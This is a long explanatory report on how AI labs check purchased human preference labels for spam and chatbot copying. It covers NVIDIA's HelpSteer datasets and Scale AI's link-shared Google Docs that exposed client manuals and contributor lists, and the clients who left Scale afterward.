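Raters who agree may have copied their answers from the same source. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, while different AI models agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement can therefore rise if contributors secretly have chatbots do their rating.

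The next table shows how the 73% in the earlier example changes when different kinds of bad labels replace honest ones. It assumes that chatbots agree with each other 90% of the time and with honest people 73% of the time. Contributors who always pick the longer answer match each other every time and honest people half the time.

| Share of bad labels | Random clicks | Always the longer answer | Copied from chatbots |
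|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 20% | 65% | 67% | 74% |
| 50% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| 80% | 51% | 83% | 84% |

A lab that looks only at agreement would rate the batch with 80% copied labels the best. A vendor that removes people for disagreeing with the others would make the problem worse, because the honest contributors in that batch disagree most often. The same happens when people coordinate their answers in a group chat.

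Comparing contributors' labels with those of its own staff can help a lab catch people who choose answers by length, since that shortcut matches honest judgment only half the time in this example. It doesn't help catch people who use chatbots, because chatbots agree with honest people as often as honest people agree with each other. To detect chatbot use, a lab can have several popular chatbots rate the same pairs. If a contributor agrees with one of them on 90 out of 100 pairs, while honest people agree with it on 73, the contributor has probably copied its choices or makes unusually similar choices on their own.

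That test works only if the rules forbid chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how a team built a large preference dataset. People checking the labels could consult search engines and several leading chatbots under strict guidelines. They still generally read the answers themselves, and the team discarded pairs that a person could not judge. Some of the agreement in such data comes from the chatbots, so the lab can't treat that agreement as independent confirmation by several people.

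### Comparing vendors and training test models

Meta's researchers noticed while working on *Llama 2* that data from different vendors or platforms could produce models that performed markedly differently. To compare two vendors fairly, a lab gives both the same prompts, answers and instructions, because a vendor with easier tasks will appear more careful. The people who judge the results don't know which vendor supplied which. The lab also has to repeat the comparison, because a vendor that knows it is competing may assign better people than it will use later.

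The most direct check is to train on the data. The lab trains one copy of a small model on data it trusts and another copy on the same data plus the new batch, keeping all other settings the same. It then tests both copies on comparisons labeled by its own staff. If the new batch lowers the score, the batch is probably flawed, even if nobody can identify a bad item. If the batch consists of written answers, the lab trains the model to imitate them, and its staff compare what the two copies write.

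Afsharrad and colleagues found that a reward model can keep most of its accuracy when many labels are random, so a training test can still miss a lot of spam. Chance also affects the measured accuracy. At an accuracy of about 70%, it typically moves the result by 1.5 points with 1,000 test comparisons, and by more with a smaller test set.

The test labels also have to come from outside the batch. If contributors favor long answers and the lab sets aside part of their work as the test, a model that has learned to favor long answers will score well.

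### Scale's work for NVIDIA

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published three preference datasets that it bought at least partly through Scale. The accompanying papers give an unusually detailed public account of how a client handled Scale's work. NVIDIA released the datasets for others to use, so it had reason to explain how it checked them.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 contributors in the United States for the first dataset. Candidates completed preliminary assignments, including an English test, and then a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Scale wrote about half the prompts, and templates generated the rest. Scale had at least two people review each annotation and also ran automated checks. NVIDIA then did its own quality check and filtered out about 20% of the original set.

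The paper appeared in November 2023, in the middle of the Bulba period. Scale could therefore run a project with entry tests and double review at about the time when, according to the former workers, it was not checking contributors' degrees for Google. The NVIDIA project may have had stricter checks because it was much smaller than a workforce that could take in 800 people at once, or because NVIDIA demanded more. No public evidence supports either explanation.

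Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 American contributors through Scale for the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) bought ratings for the third dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from two vendors. Scale supplied ratings of general, scientific and coding answers, and Translated supplied ratings in other languages. Contributors chose the better of two answers, said how much better it was and gave a short reason.

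| | *HelpSteer* | *HelpSteer2* | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | About 200, through Scale | About 1,000, through Scale | More than 6,400, through Scale and Translated |
| People per item | 1 | 3 to 5, on average 3.41 | 3 to 5 |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Not measurable with one label | Helpfulness: 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data | 0.890 |
| Final size | 37,120 rated answers | 21,362 rated answers | 40,476 pairs of answers |

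The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. NVIDIA used a weighted version, in which a large disagreement counts much more than a small one. A kappa of 0.890 therefore doesn't mean people gave the same answer 89% of the time.

Agreement on helpfulness in the 2024 dataset was low at first. Wang and colleagues then worked with Scale to clarify how the instructions applied to unusual cases, such as unclear prompts. Scale removed the work of people whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Where an item had up to five ratings, NVIDIA kept only the three closest to one another. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which people still disagreed strongly.

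That rise comes partly from better work and partly from discarding labels that disagree. The third dataset shows how large the effect of discarding them can be. Its scale has three steps in favor of each answer and no neutral option. If five people choose at random, at least three must favor the same answer, and those three scores can't differ by more than two steps. If the lab keeps the three closest scores, these random labels always pass NVIDIA's limit on disagreement, and their weighted kappa is above 0.8.

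The real ratings were clearly far better than random. A reward model trained only on the data that Scale supplied scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, another collection of answer pairs. Training on random labels would have produced scores close to 50%. The evidence for the data's quality comes from these tests, not from the kappa of 0.890. A buyer checking what a vendor delivered should ask for the agreement rate calculated before any outliers were removed.

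About half of all annotations for the 2024 dataset were excluded from the final version. This is the closest public figure to a rejection rate for ratings collected through Scale, but it isn't a spam rate, because keeping three labels out of an average of 3.41 discards about 12% of them regardless of quality. The last filter removed about a tenth of the samples. If the average of 3.41 describes the data before filtering, these two steps account for roughly 21% of all annotations, and more than half of the exclusions must have happened at other stages, such as Scale's removal of untrusted contributors. The paper doesn't separate what Scale removed before delivery from what NVIDIA rejected afterwards, the distinction that matters for Bulba.

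The extra labels seem to have been worth paying for. The same Llama 3 model scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on the first dataset and 88.8% after training on the second, which was smaller. NVIDIA had also switched to better answers and a different mix of prompts, so repeated labels can't account for the whole improvement.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* also provides a rare comparison of Scale's data with data from another vendor, Translated. Scale's contributors usually rated one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often rated the two nearly equal. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained their contributors differently, or that the non-English prompts may have been easier. Because the two vendors worked on different tasks, the data can't show which explanation is right.

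The reward models trained on the two vendors' data also differed in how much they favored long answers. The model trained on Scale's data scored a short good answer above a short bad one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the bad answer was long. For the model trained on Translated's data, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Raters taking shortcuts can cause this kind of bias, but so can honest raters or the choice of prompts.

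Scale's data did better when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model based on Scale's data, and to 69.8 with the other. A lab that compared the two vendors only on RM-Bench would have preferred the one whose data improved the chatbot less.

Data can also do badly in a training test because contributors followed their instructions. A reward model trained only on the coding data scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, where guessing scores 50%. NVIDIA had told contributors to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark measures only correctness. The researchers think this difference may explain the low score.

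The same paper reports that 15.4% of the contributors who rated code were in Egypt, one of the countries that Scale had excluded, according to Scale memos that Inc. reported on. Only the United States and India supplied more. NVIDIA began collecting these data around August 2024, a few months after the Bulba period, so the ban on Egyptian contributors must have been temporary or have applied only to some projects.

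### Earlier checks at OpenAI and Meta

NVIDIA collected at least three judgments on every item in its later datasets. For the 2020 summarization work, OpenAI usually collected only one per item because it preferred to have more comparisons. Each worker got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers also rated some items themselves, showed workers where they disagreed, and dismissed the lowest performers.

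The researchers also tested using the most common choice of three people, which raised agreement with their own labels from 72% to 77% at three times the price. Removing workers with low agreement didn't improve the reward model, and keeping labels that workers had marked as uncertain was better than discarding them. These results are consistent with random errors, which mostly cancel out. They are weak evidence about a project with organized spam, because the researchers chose their workers carefully, paid them by the hour and talked to them in a shared chat room and on video calls.

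For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidate labelers on how well they agreed with its researchers when ranking answers and recognizing sensitive text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives 75% agreement as an approximate pass mark. Candidates also wrote sample answers to sensitive prompts, with a target average grade of 6 out of 7. Those who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than a separate group from the same vendors that had not taken the test, which agreed 77.3% of the time. The test may still have selected people who were better at recognizing harmful text.

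To see whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers also divided their workers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the workers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. A lab could use the same method to check new contributors. If a fifth of a new group's ratings were random clicks, the models' accuracy on that group would fall from 69.6% to about 66%.

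*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about this kind of data work, reports that Meta's contributors on *Llama 2* had to pass tests in grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics, grading and writing. Meta found that many written examples from third parties lacked variety or quality. It set aside millions of them and got better results from 27,540 examples bought from its own vendors. A team of content managers reviewed these by hand before training.

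The researchers also closely compared human answers with the trained model's answers in 180 examples. If 1% of all the examples had been spam, a random sample of 180 would have missed it 16% of the time. But Meta was mainly judging general quality. It found that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones, which led it to spend more on ratings and less on written answers. This also means that a contributor who pasted in text from a good chatbot would have been hard to catch by looking for poor quality.

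Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of ratings as a test. Its reward model for helpfulness predicted 63.2% of people's choices about helpfulness. Accuracy was 80.7% when people had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. If a fifth of the labels in a new test set were random, the average would fall to about 60.6% even with an unchanged reward model. On 1,000 comparisons, a drop of that size could easily be chance, so Meta would have needed several batches to notice it. A batch with more close pairs would also score lower, even without any spam, because the model is less accurate on them.

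Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows how a strict automatic filter can remove valuable data. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. This initially lowered the model's test results because the filter mostly removed the hardest problems. Meta then revised some of the hard examples until they passed. The answers in these examples came from AI models, but a lab that uses the same kind of filter on data it buys could easily discard the expert work it paid most for.

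### What newer model reports leave out

Chalkidis searched the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to the same ten questions. Most of the answers came from early papers such as those on InstructGPT and Llama 2. Newer reports mainly cover test results and new abilities. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that several data platforms manage the people who rate and test its models. Meta's description of Llama 4 mentions human data from vendors, as well as AI programs that help select good prompts and answers. Chalkidis found nothing about how OpenAI recruited or screened people for GPT-4 and its successors.

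Google's reports on Gemini give just as little detail on this point. They confirm that people compared answers and that Google trained reward models on the results, but not how many comparisons it collected or whether it filtered them. They cover the choice of raters only in general statements about diversity and good practice in buying data.

None of these statements gives the number of items that staff read, the agreement rate before filtering or the share of a delivery that the lab sent back, so outsiders can't tell which labs check carefully and which trust their vendors. The survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it can't show whether the model reports of 2026 are more open. Labs have reasons to say little, since good data give them an advantage and a published rejection rate would embarrass a vendor they may still need.

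### What is known of Google's checks

There appears to be no public account of how Google checked the work it received from Scale. Landymore's retelling of the Inc. investigation describes Scale's filters and includes Scale's denial, but mentions no check by Google. Google may have checked the work thoroughly or very little.

Some reporting from the same period concerns other work on Bard. In July 2023, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quoted a contractor who described colleagues as scared, stressed and underpaid, and said this was bad for quality. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that contractors' instructions did not require "a rigorous fact check". In one example, contractors had to judge Bard's advice on the dose of a blood pressure drug.

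No public evidence shows that these contractors checked Scale's deliveries, and their instructions may have been reasonable for quick ratings of many answers. But if Google had used similar people with similar instructions to audit Bulba, those reviewers would have caught gibberish and missed much of the incorrect information. Agreement rates apply only to ratings, so they would not have helped find those errors.

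### Records that would test Scale's claim

Scale's claim that it removed spam before delivery can be tested. The most useful record would be a list of every Bulba submission with the contributor's account, the reviewers' decisions and the date Scale sent the work to Google, if it did. Someone could compare the delivery dates with the dates Scale removed accounts for spam. If an account submitted spam for three weeks and Scale delivered work every week, some of that spam probably reached Google before Scale removed the account. Scale's claim would then be wrong for that account, even if it later replaced the bad answers. Lists of suspected cheaters, like those Business Insider found, aren't enough to test the claim without the delivery dates.

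Such a comparison covers only the spam that Scale noticed. To check for the rest, independent experts would have to read a random sample of the delivered answers without knowing whose work Scale had rejected elsewhere. If 300 answers contained no spam, the experts could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the delivery was spam. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers. Finding even one or two spam answers would show that some got through, but no sample could completely rule it out.

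Google's records would also help, especially its audit results, the batches it rejected and any refunds or replacements it received. Complaints from Google would show that spam had reached it, while a lack of complaints could mean either that the data was clean or that Google's checks were weak. If Google has kept the Bulba data, it can check it for spam without Scale's cooperation. Experts spending 15 minutes on each answer could review 300 answers in about 75 hours.

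## How confidential client documents came to be open to anyone with the link

Contributors need a client lab's instructions before they can start its tasks. Scale kept many of these instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Spreadsheets about the contributors were open in the same way, though other contributors had no need to see them.

### How link sharing works

Google's help pages describe three sharing settings for a file. Only people who have been given access can open a restricted file, while anyone can find a public one through Google Search. Under the setting in between, "Anyone with the link", anyone who has the file's web address can open it without signing in to a Google account. The owner also chooses whether these people can only read the file, comment on it or edit it.

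The address of a link-shared file works like a password that everyone shares. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* recommends that web developers put at least 120 random bits in such an address. Someone trying a billion addresses a second would then need about 20 billion billion years, on average, to find a particular one, so outsiders get in through leaked addresses.

Leaks are common because people and software don't usually treat a web address as a secret. Browsers keep it in their history and may copy that history to other devices. Browser extensions can read it, and so can anyone watching a shared screen. Tennison points out that someone trying to visit a page can accidentally send its address to a search engine, for example by pasting it with a stray space.

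Google Search doesn't automatically list files shared by link, but it can once a file's address is discoverable on the public web. A contractor for Pageloot, a company that makes QR codes, saved login details in a link-shared Google Doc, and the details later appeared in Google Search, according to Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026). One contributor could have exposed a Scale file in this way by posting its link in an online forum when asking for help.

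One open file can also lead to others. Project instructions often link to examples, answers to common questions and forms for reporting problems. If those files are also open to anyone with the link, a reader of the instructions can open them too. If every file linked to three new ones, a person who started with one address could open 40 files after three rounds of clicking and 121 after four.

Sharing a folder by link can expose files even faster, because Google applies a folder's access settings to everything inside it. If a manager puts a spreadsheet about pay into a link-shared folder of instructions, anyone with the folder's link can open the spreadsheet, even if the manager never checked its own settings. Some of Scale's files may have become public by accident in this way.

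Edit rights add further risks. An editor can rewrite or delete the text and, unless the owner turns this setting off, can also share the file and change who has access, as Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* explains.

A link also keeps working after a contributor leaves. Someone Scale removes for spam loses their Outlier account but can still open the instructions from their browser history. The only way to cut off one person's access is to close the link for everyone, including contributors in the middle of a task, so managers have a reason to delay closing it. The Japanese game developer Ateam left files open from March 2017 to November 2023. Malwarebytes reports that the 1,369 files held personal data on 935,779 people.

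Turning off link sharing does not delete copies people have already made. Google lets readers download a file unless its owner disables downloading, and no setting can stop someone from photographing the screen.

### Why it was convenient for Scale

Link sharing saves the most work when many people join and leave. If a project has ten files and 50 of its 500 contributors are replaced each week, someone who manages individual invitations has to remove 50 people from each file and add 50 others, which makes 1,000 changes a week. A shared link requires no changes because new contributors need only the address.

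Google also limits individual invitations to 600 addresses per file. A former queue manager remembered 800 people joining one team, so a manager who had to get them working the same day could not have invited them all individually to one document.

But Scale's managers could have put contributors in a Google group and shared the files with the group's single address. Google's *Tips to share your files* recommends groups partly because removing a person from the group also ends their access to everything shared with it. Eligible business accounts can also set individual invitations to expire within a year.

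| Method | Who can open the files | Changes per week in the example | When a contributor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the link | Anyone who has the addresses | 0 | Access continues |
| Individual invitations | Up to 600 invited addresses per file | 1,000 | Someone has to remove the person from every file |
| Google group | Members of the group | 100 | Removal from the group closes all the files |
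| Invitations that expire | Invited people, until a set date | 500 | Access ends on that date, unless someone ends it sooner |

An expiry date works well for a contract that ends on a known day. But spammers the vendor wants to shut out immediately keep their access until that date, and if the project runs late, honest contributors can't read their instructions. A group handles both cases better, as long as someone keeps its membership up to date.

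Software could do most of that work. Outlier already has to keep track of who may take which tasks, so Scale could have automatically added people to a group when they joined a project and removed them when they left. It could also have shown the instructions only inside Outlier, so that contributors who lost their accounts would also lose access to the instructions. Scale therefore didn't have to use link sharing, though the size of its workforce made it tempting.

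Scale also had the contact details it needed to restrict access. Its open spreadsheets listed contributors' personal Gmail addresses, which it could have used to invite people individually or add them to a Google group.

None of these methods solves the problem of rented accounts. The owner of an Outlier account can forward the instructions to the person who does the work, or hand over the Google password as well. Individual access would still have kept out strangers who found a link, and it would have let Scale block one account without affecting the others.

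About 18 months before Business Insider reported on the open files, CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies that they must turn off "anyone with the link" sharing. It said that letting people view files without signing in reduces oversight and makes a data breach more likely. An administrator can turn off the option for a whole organization by unchecking one box. The rule did not apply to Scale, but CISA suggested that other organizations might find its advice useful.

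Other companies were careless too, though usually not to this degree. A 2026 Malwarebytes article cites a scan of about 6.5 million Google Drive files that the security company Metomic ran roughly three years earlier. Just over a third of the files were shared with people outside the organization, but only 0.5% were fully public.

It is unclear whether Scale's senior managers chose this system or project staff adopted it one file at a time. The second seems likely for at least some files, since nobody would deliberately publish a list of suspected cheaters. But the company was responsible either way, because its administrators could have blocked public links for everyone.

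### What Business Insider could open

Business Insider reported on 24 June 2025 that it could read thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs connected with Scale's work for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The 85 files are a minimum, because reporters can count only the files they find. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes the findings in detail. Contributors called the system "incredibly janky".

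The Google material included at least seven instruction manuals marked confidential. They described weaknesses Google saw in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contributors should correct them.

The Meta files contained labeled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive its speech should be. A written rule about expressiveness leaves a lot to interpretation, but examples let a reader hear what Meta wanted and imitate it.

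The xAI documents covered at least ten projects. One of them, "Project Xylophone", had 700 prompts meant to improve a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of subjects. The prompts show which kinds of conversation xAI was paying people to improve.

The people doing the tasks didn't need the files about contributors. Spreadsheets covering thousands of people put private email addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". Other files covered pay and pay disputes, and one listed people Scale had banned by mistake.

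Some of the 85 files were open for editing as well as reading, so strangers could have changed the instructions in those files. Malwarebytes' retelling suggests that all of them were editable, but Ticong's more detailed summary, written the day after the report, says only that some were.

### Why the code names didn't hide the clients

Scale's code names for its clients didn't always hide them from contributors. Some of the Google files still carried Google's branding.

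A contributor can also identify the client from a chatbot's answers. Contributors may spend hours asking it questions, and one answer that mentions its developer is enough. Scale couldn't prevent this by removing logos from documents, because it couldn't control everything a client's unfinished model might write.

A code name also stops hiding the client once one contributor reveals what it means. It may then make leaks worse, because an unusual word is easy to search for. Someone who knows that "Bulba" refers to Google's chatbot can search forums for it and find discussions or links that would be hard to spot among millions of results for "Google".

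The code names also made the open links more dangerous. If managers believed the names hid whose instructions a file contained, they had less reason to worry about who could open it. But a code name couldn't hide the client when the client's logo was on the page.

### The comparison of Bard with ChatGPT

On 13 June, eleven days before its report on the open files, Business Insider had published another report based on Scale documents. It described how contributors compared Bard's answers, including ones they had rewritten, with ChatGPT's. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* says that contributors generated thousands of ChatGPT answers for these comparisons. It adds that Scale's managers noted that ChatGPT's answers had better formatting and more interesting facts, and offered a 15% bonus for answers that beat ChatGPT's.

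OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using ChatGPT's output to train competing models. Google denied that anyone had used ChatGPT to train its models. Scale also denied this, saying it "did not, and does not, use ChatGPT responses to train Gemini or any models" and calling the comparisons "standard side-by-side evaluations".

The denial is plausible if contributors only judged which answer was better. A developer can learn from such comparisons that its chatbot's answers are duller than a competitor's without training on the competitor's answers. Companies routinely compare products this way.

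The bonus makes the distinction less clear. A contributor who reads ChatGPT's answer and is then paid to make Bard's better will probably borrow some of ChatGPT's facts or structure. If Google later trained on the rewritten answer, ChatGPT would have influenced the model even though none of its answers were in the training data. Scale's statement would still be literally true. The published details don't show whether Google trained on these rewrites.

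The bonus may also have encouraged spam. Contributors could see ChatGPT's answer, and the quickest way to write something slightly better was to copy it and make a few changes. The documents Inc. described mention reasoning written by ChatGPT in the same program. Some of it may have come from people who took this shortcut, though no evidence directly connects the two.

Google had faced a similar accusation in 2023. TechRadar's *Google denies that Bard AI copied ChatGPT’s homework* reports that Jacob Devlin, an engineer who had left Google over the matter, claimed the company had trained Bard on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Google denied that too. Neither claim confirms the other, because Devlin's was about text collected from a website and the 2025 report was about the work of paid contributors.

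### Whether anyone else read the files

Business Insider showed that Scale's files were exposed to outsiders, since its own reporters could read them. It found no sign of a breach, in which someone actually reads files without permission. Nobody has reported that a competitor or criminal opened Scale's files.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. According to Google's *Drive log events*, Drive logs edits and downloads by people who aren't signed in, but not views. Someone with the link could therefore have read an entire manual without signing in or leaving any trace in Scale's logs.

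Visitors who were signed in to Google are hard to identify too. The log lists people from outside the organization as anonymous unless the file was shared with them individually or through a group, and it doesn't record their internet addresses. Most contributors counted as outsiders, so in the log for a popular manual, a competitor's visit would be indistinguishable from thousands of anonymous visits by contributors doing their jobs.

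The more likely a breach was to leave evidence, the more the lack of evidence counts against one. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that a competitor read the files. If reading them would leave a recognizable trace 90% of the time, finding no trace should lower that estimate to about 4%. If it would leave one only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 28%. Link sharing is much closer to the second case.

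Logs are more useful for finding out whether someone tampered with the files, because they include edits even by people who aren't signed in. Scale could check for unexpected changes to its instructions, at least for the period its logs still cover. It would learn when a change was made, but probably not who made it.

### What competitors could have learned

A competitor that read Google's manuals would have learned where Bard was weak and what Google considered a good answer. It could have advertised its own strength on complex questions or copied Google's rules for its own contributors. Business Insider showed that this information was available, but such harm is only a possibility.

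Such information becomes less useful over time. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini by the time of the report, and a list of Bard's faults was of little use against a much newer model. Rules for judging answers stay useful longer. The risk was therefore greatest in the months after Scale wrote the manuals, if the links were already open then.

A lab that hires a large outside workforce has to expect some of its instructions to leak, even with perfect access settings. If 1,000 contributors need to read a manual and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it to a competitor, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

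This argument makes link sharing look less serious for ordinary instructions, but it doesn't justify leaving the spreadsheets open. Only a few managers needed them, and Scale could have restricted access with almost no effort. Link sharing meant that anyone who came across a spreadsheet's address could leak it, not just those managers.

Scale considers some of its internal documents valuable to competitors. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that the documents at issue in Scale's lawsuit against Mercor included strategies for a large customer. According to Scale, Mercor's lawyer "conceded" that the files were still on the personal Google Drive of Eugene Ling, the former executive accused of taking them, and that Ling was working on that customer's account at Mercor.

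These are allegations by one side, and the case doesn't concern the 85 open files. Ling could presumably open the documents as part of his job, so turning off public links would not have stopped him. But the lawsuit makes it hard for Scale to argue that documents about its clients would be useless to a competitor.

### Leaked prompts

A competitor could have saved time writing good prompts by using xAI's 700 prompts from Project Xylophone to collect answers for its own chatbot. There is no evidence that anyone did. The saving would also have been modest, since 700 prompts are few for chatbot training and collecting the answers usually costs more than writing the prompts.

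A leak does more damage when a lab uses the prompts as a test. If a prompt and its correct answer appear on the public web, a developer may unknowingly collect both and train a model on them. The model can then repeat the answer from memory, so its test score no longer shows how well it handles new questions.

Suppose a model would normally get 60% of 700 test questions right, but it has memorized the answers to 70 of them. Its expected score rises to 64%. Chance alone typically moves a score on 700 questions by about two points, so a lab could easily mistake the four-point increase for real progress.

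This harm is possible in xAI's case, but less likely than the example suggests. Business Insider described the prompts as material for improving conversation, not as a secret test, and open-ended conversation rarely has a single correct answer to memorize. Web crawlers also can't find a link-shared file until it becomes discoverable.

### What happened to contributors' privacy

Contributors had already lost privacy, whether or not a hacker ever used the list. Anyone with the link could read that Scale considered a particular person a cheat, and that person could not know who had seen it. The harm was worst for people whom Scale had wrongly accused.

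The lists could also help criminals impersonate Scale. A criminal could write to a contributor in Scale's name, mention the right project, say that the account had been flagged for cheating, and ask the contributor to appeal by logging in through a fake page. The message would be more convincing than a clumsy scam because it would contain details that only Scale was supposed to have.

An impostor could profit even if few contributors fell for the scam. If the impostor wrote to 3,000 contributors and 1% gave up their passwords, the impostor would have 30 accounts, worth $4,500 at the $150 per account that one seller demanded from AlgorithmWatch's investigators. Honest contributors would be locked out of their work and might be blamed for spam that the buyers submitted.

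Competing vendors could have used the same lists to recruit the people Scale rated "high quality". That might have helped those contributors by giving them another offer, but Scale could have lost some of its best workers. The exposure of the addresses and ratings is documented, but no public evidence shows that anyone, whether impostor or recruiter, used them.

### How changed instructions could affect the data

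With open edit rights, someone could also change a rule in any file that contained instructions, and thousands of honest contributors would then follow it. For example, that person could change "prefer the more accurate answer" to "prefer the more detailed answer". The contributors would all shift their ratings in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not correct the error, just as it does not correct for spammers who always choose the longer answer.

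The effect would depend on how long the change lasted. If honest contributors prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, a false rule that makes everyone pick the longer one would reverse the overall preference once it applied to more than a sixth of the ratings. In a 30-day project with the same number of ratings each day, that would take more than five days.

Someone would probably notice a crude change before then, because experienced contributors know the rules and would ask about it. A small change in wording is more dangerous because contributors might take it for a routine client update, especially on a project whose instructions change often.

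Some of the usual quality checks would miss the problem or make it worse. Contributors would still agree with one another because they were all following the same rule. Those who followed the altered rule would fail gold tasks, because Scale had set the answers before the rule changed. Scale might then ban careful contributors and keep those who had never read the new instructions.

Accidental edits are more likely than sabotage. When thousands of people can edit a document, one of them may delete a paragraph while trying to copy it, or type a note in the wrong place. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so a manager can restore the text, but by then some contributors will have worked from the damaged version.

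An editor could also put a link to a fake login page in the instructions. Contributors would be more likely to trust it there than in an email, because they expect to follow the instructions. The link could also fool people whose email addresses weren't in the open spreadsheets.

Business Insider found files that anyone could edit, but nobody has reported a malicious change to any of them or a batch of ratings spoiled by one. A client lab could check for changes by comparing its own copy of the instructions with the version contributors were reading, if the vendor kept that version.

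## What Scale and its clients did after the reports

By 25 June 2025, a day after Business Insider reported on the open files, Scale had turned off public sharing of its documents and announced a "thorough investigation", according to Ticong. Scale did this by changing one setting, but managers then had to give contributors access individually or through a group.

It is unclear how long the files had been open, or how soon Scale acted once reporters contacted it. Google's manuals were about Bard, a name that Google dropped in February 2024. If Scale shared the manuals by link from the start, strangers could have read them for at least 16 months.

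More than 17 months later, no findings from the investigation appear to be public. The findings could show who approved the public links, whether any outsider changed the instructions, and whether Scale warned the contributors listed in the open spreadsheets.

### The assurance of 18 June

Six days before the report on the open files, Scale told customers on its blog that it would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. In that post, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) also wrote that Scale kept each customer's data "securely isolated" and protected it in several ways.

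Some of the files were probably open to the public that day, since Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages before publishing on 24 June. Anyone at Meta who had the links could have opened Google's manuals and xAI's prompts without help from Scale. A promise not to give Meta access therefore did little to protect these files, though there is no evidence that anyone at Meta opened them.

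Lennon and Levinson also pointed to outside security tests and to three standards, SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. A SOC 2 auditor examines the controls on a defined system, ISO 27001 certifies how a company manages security within a stated scope, and FedRAMP approves particular cloud services for US federal agencies. None of these proves that everything a company stores is safe. Scale could have met all three while its project staff shared manuals by public link, especially if the auditors never looked at those documents. The blog post doesn't mention shared documents.

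The assurances about Wang dealt with a different risk. As a board member, he would have no part in daily operations and would have to keep customers' information confidential and step aside when his two roles conflicted. Such rules can limit what a director learns from then on, but they can't remove what Wang had already learned about other labs' projects as chief executive. A few other Scale employees were moving to Meta with him.

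### When the clients pulled back

Several clients had begun to leave before the public knew about the spam or the open files. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites five unnamed people who said Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google had talked to several of Scale's competitors that week and wanted to move all its key contracts.

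| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By mid-2024 | Google is looking for additional data vendors. |
| Second half of 2024 | OpenAI begins to conclude that Scale no longer suits its needs, by its own later account. |
| 12 June 2025 | Meta announces its investment. |
| 14 June | News sites carry Reuters' report that Google plans to leave and that Microsoft and xAI are pulling back. |
| 18 June | Scale assures customers that their data are safe. |
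| By 19 June | OpenAI confirms that it is phasing out its work with Scale. |
| Later in June | Inc. reports the spam, and Business Insider reports the open files on 24 June. |
| 16 July | Scale announces that it is cutting about 14% of its staff. |

Business Insider had published one critical article earlier, on 13 June, about the comparisons of Bard with ChatGPT, but Google was already talking to other vendors that week.

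Google was Scale's largest client. According to Reuters' sources, it spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Two of the sources said Google could leave quickly because of how data-labeling contracts are structured.

The evidence for these departures varies. OpenAI confirmed that it had left. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and a single source told Reuters that xAI wanted to leave. But contributors' accounts support the reports on Google and xAI. In VnExpress's retelling of Business Insider interviews, a contributor on Google-related tasks said that work "may have dried up almost completely". Three others said their work for xAI had stopped since the Meta deal. They had worked on Xylophone, the project whose 700 prompts were in the open files.

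OpenAI's position seemed to change within a week. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that the company bought from many vendors and didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" because of an acquisition. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, took this to mean the work with Scale would continue. Days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was ending. The spokesperson explained that OpenAI had been reducing its reliance on Scale before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

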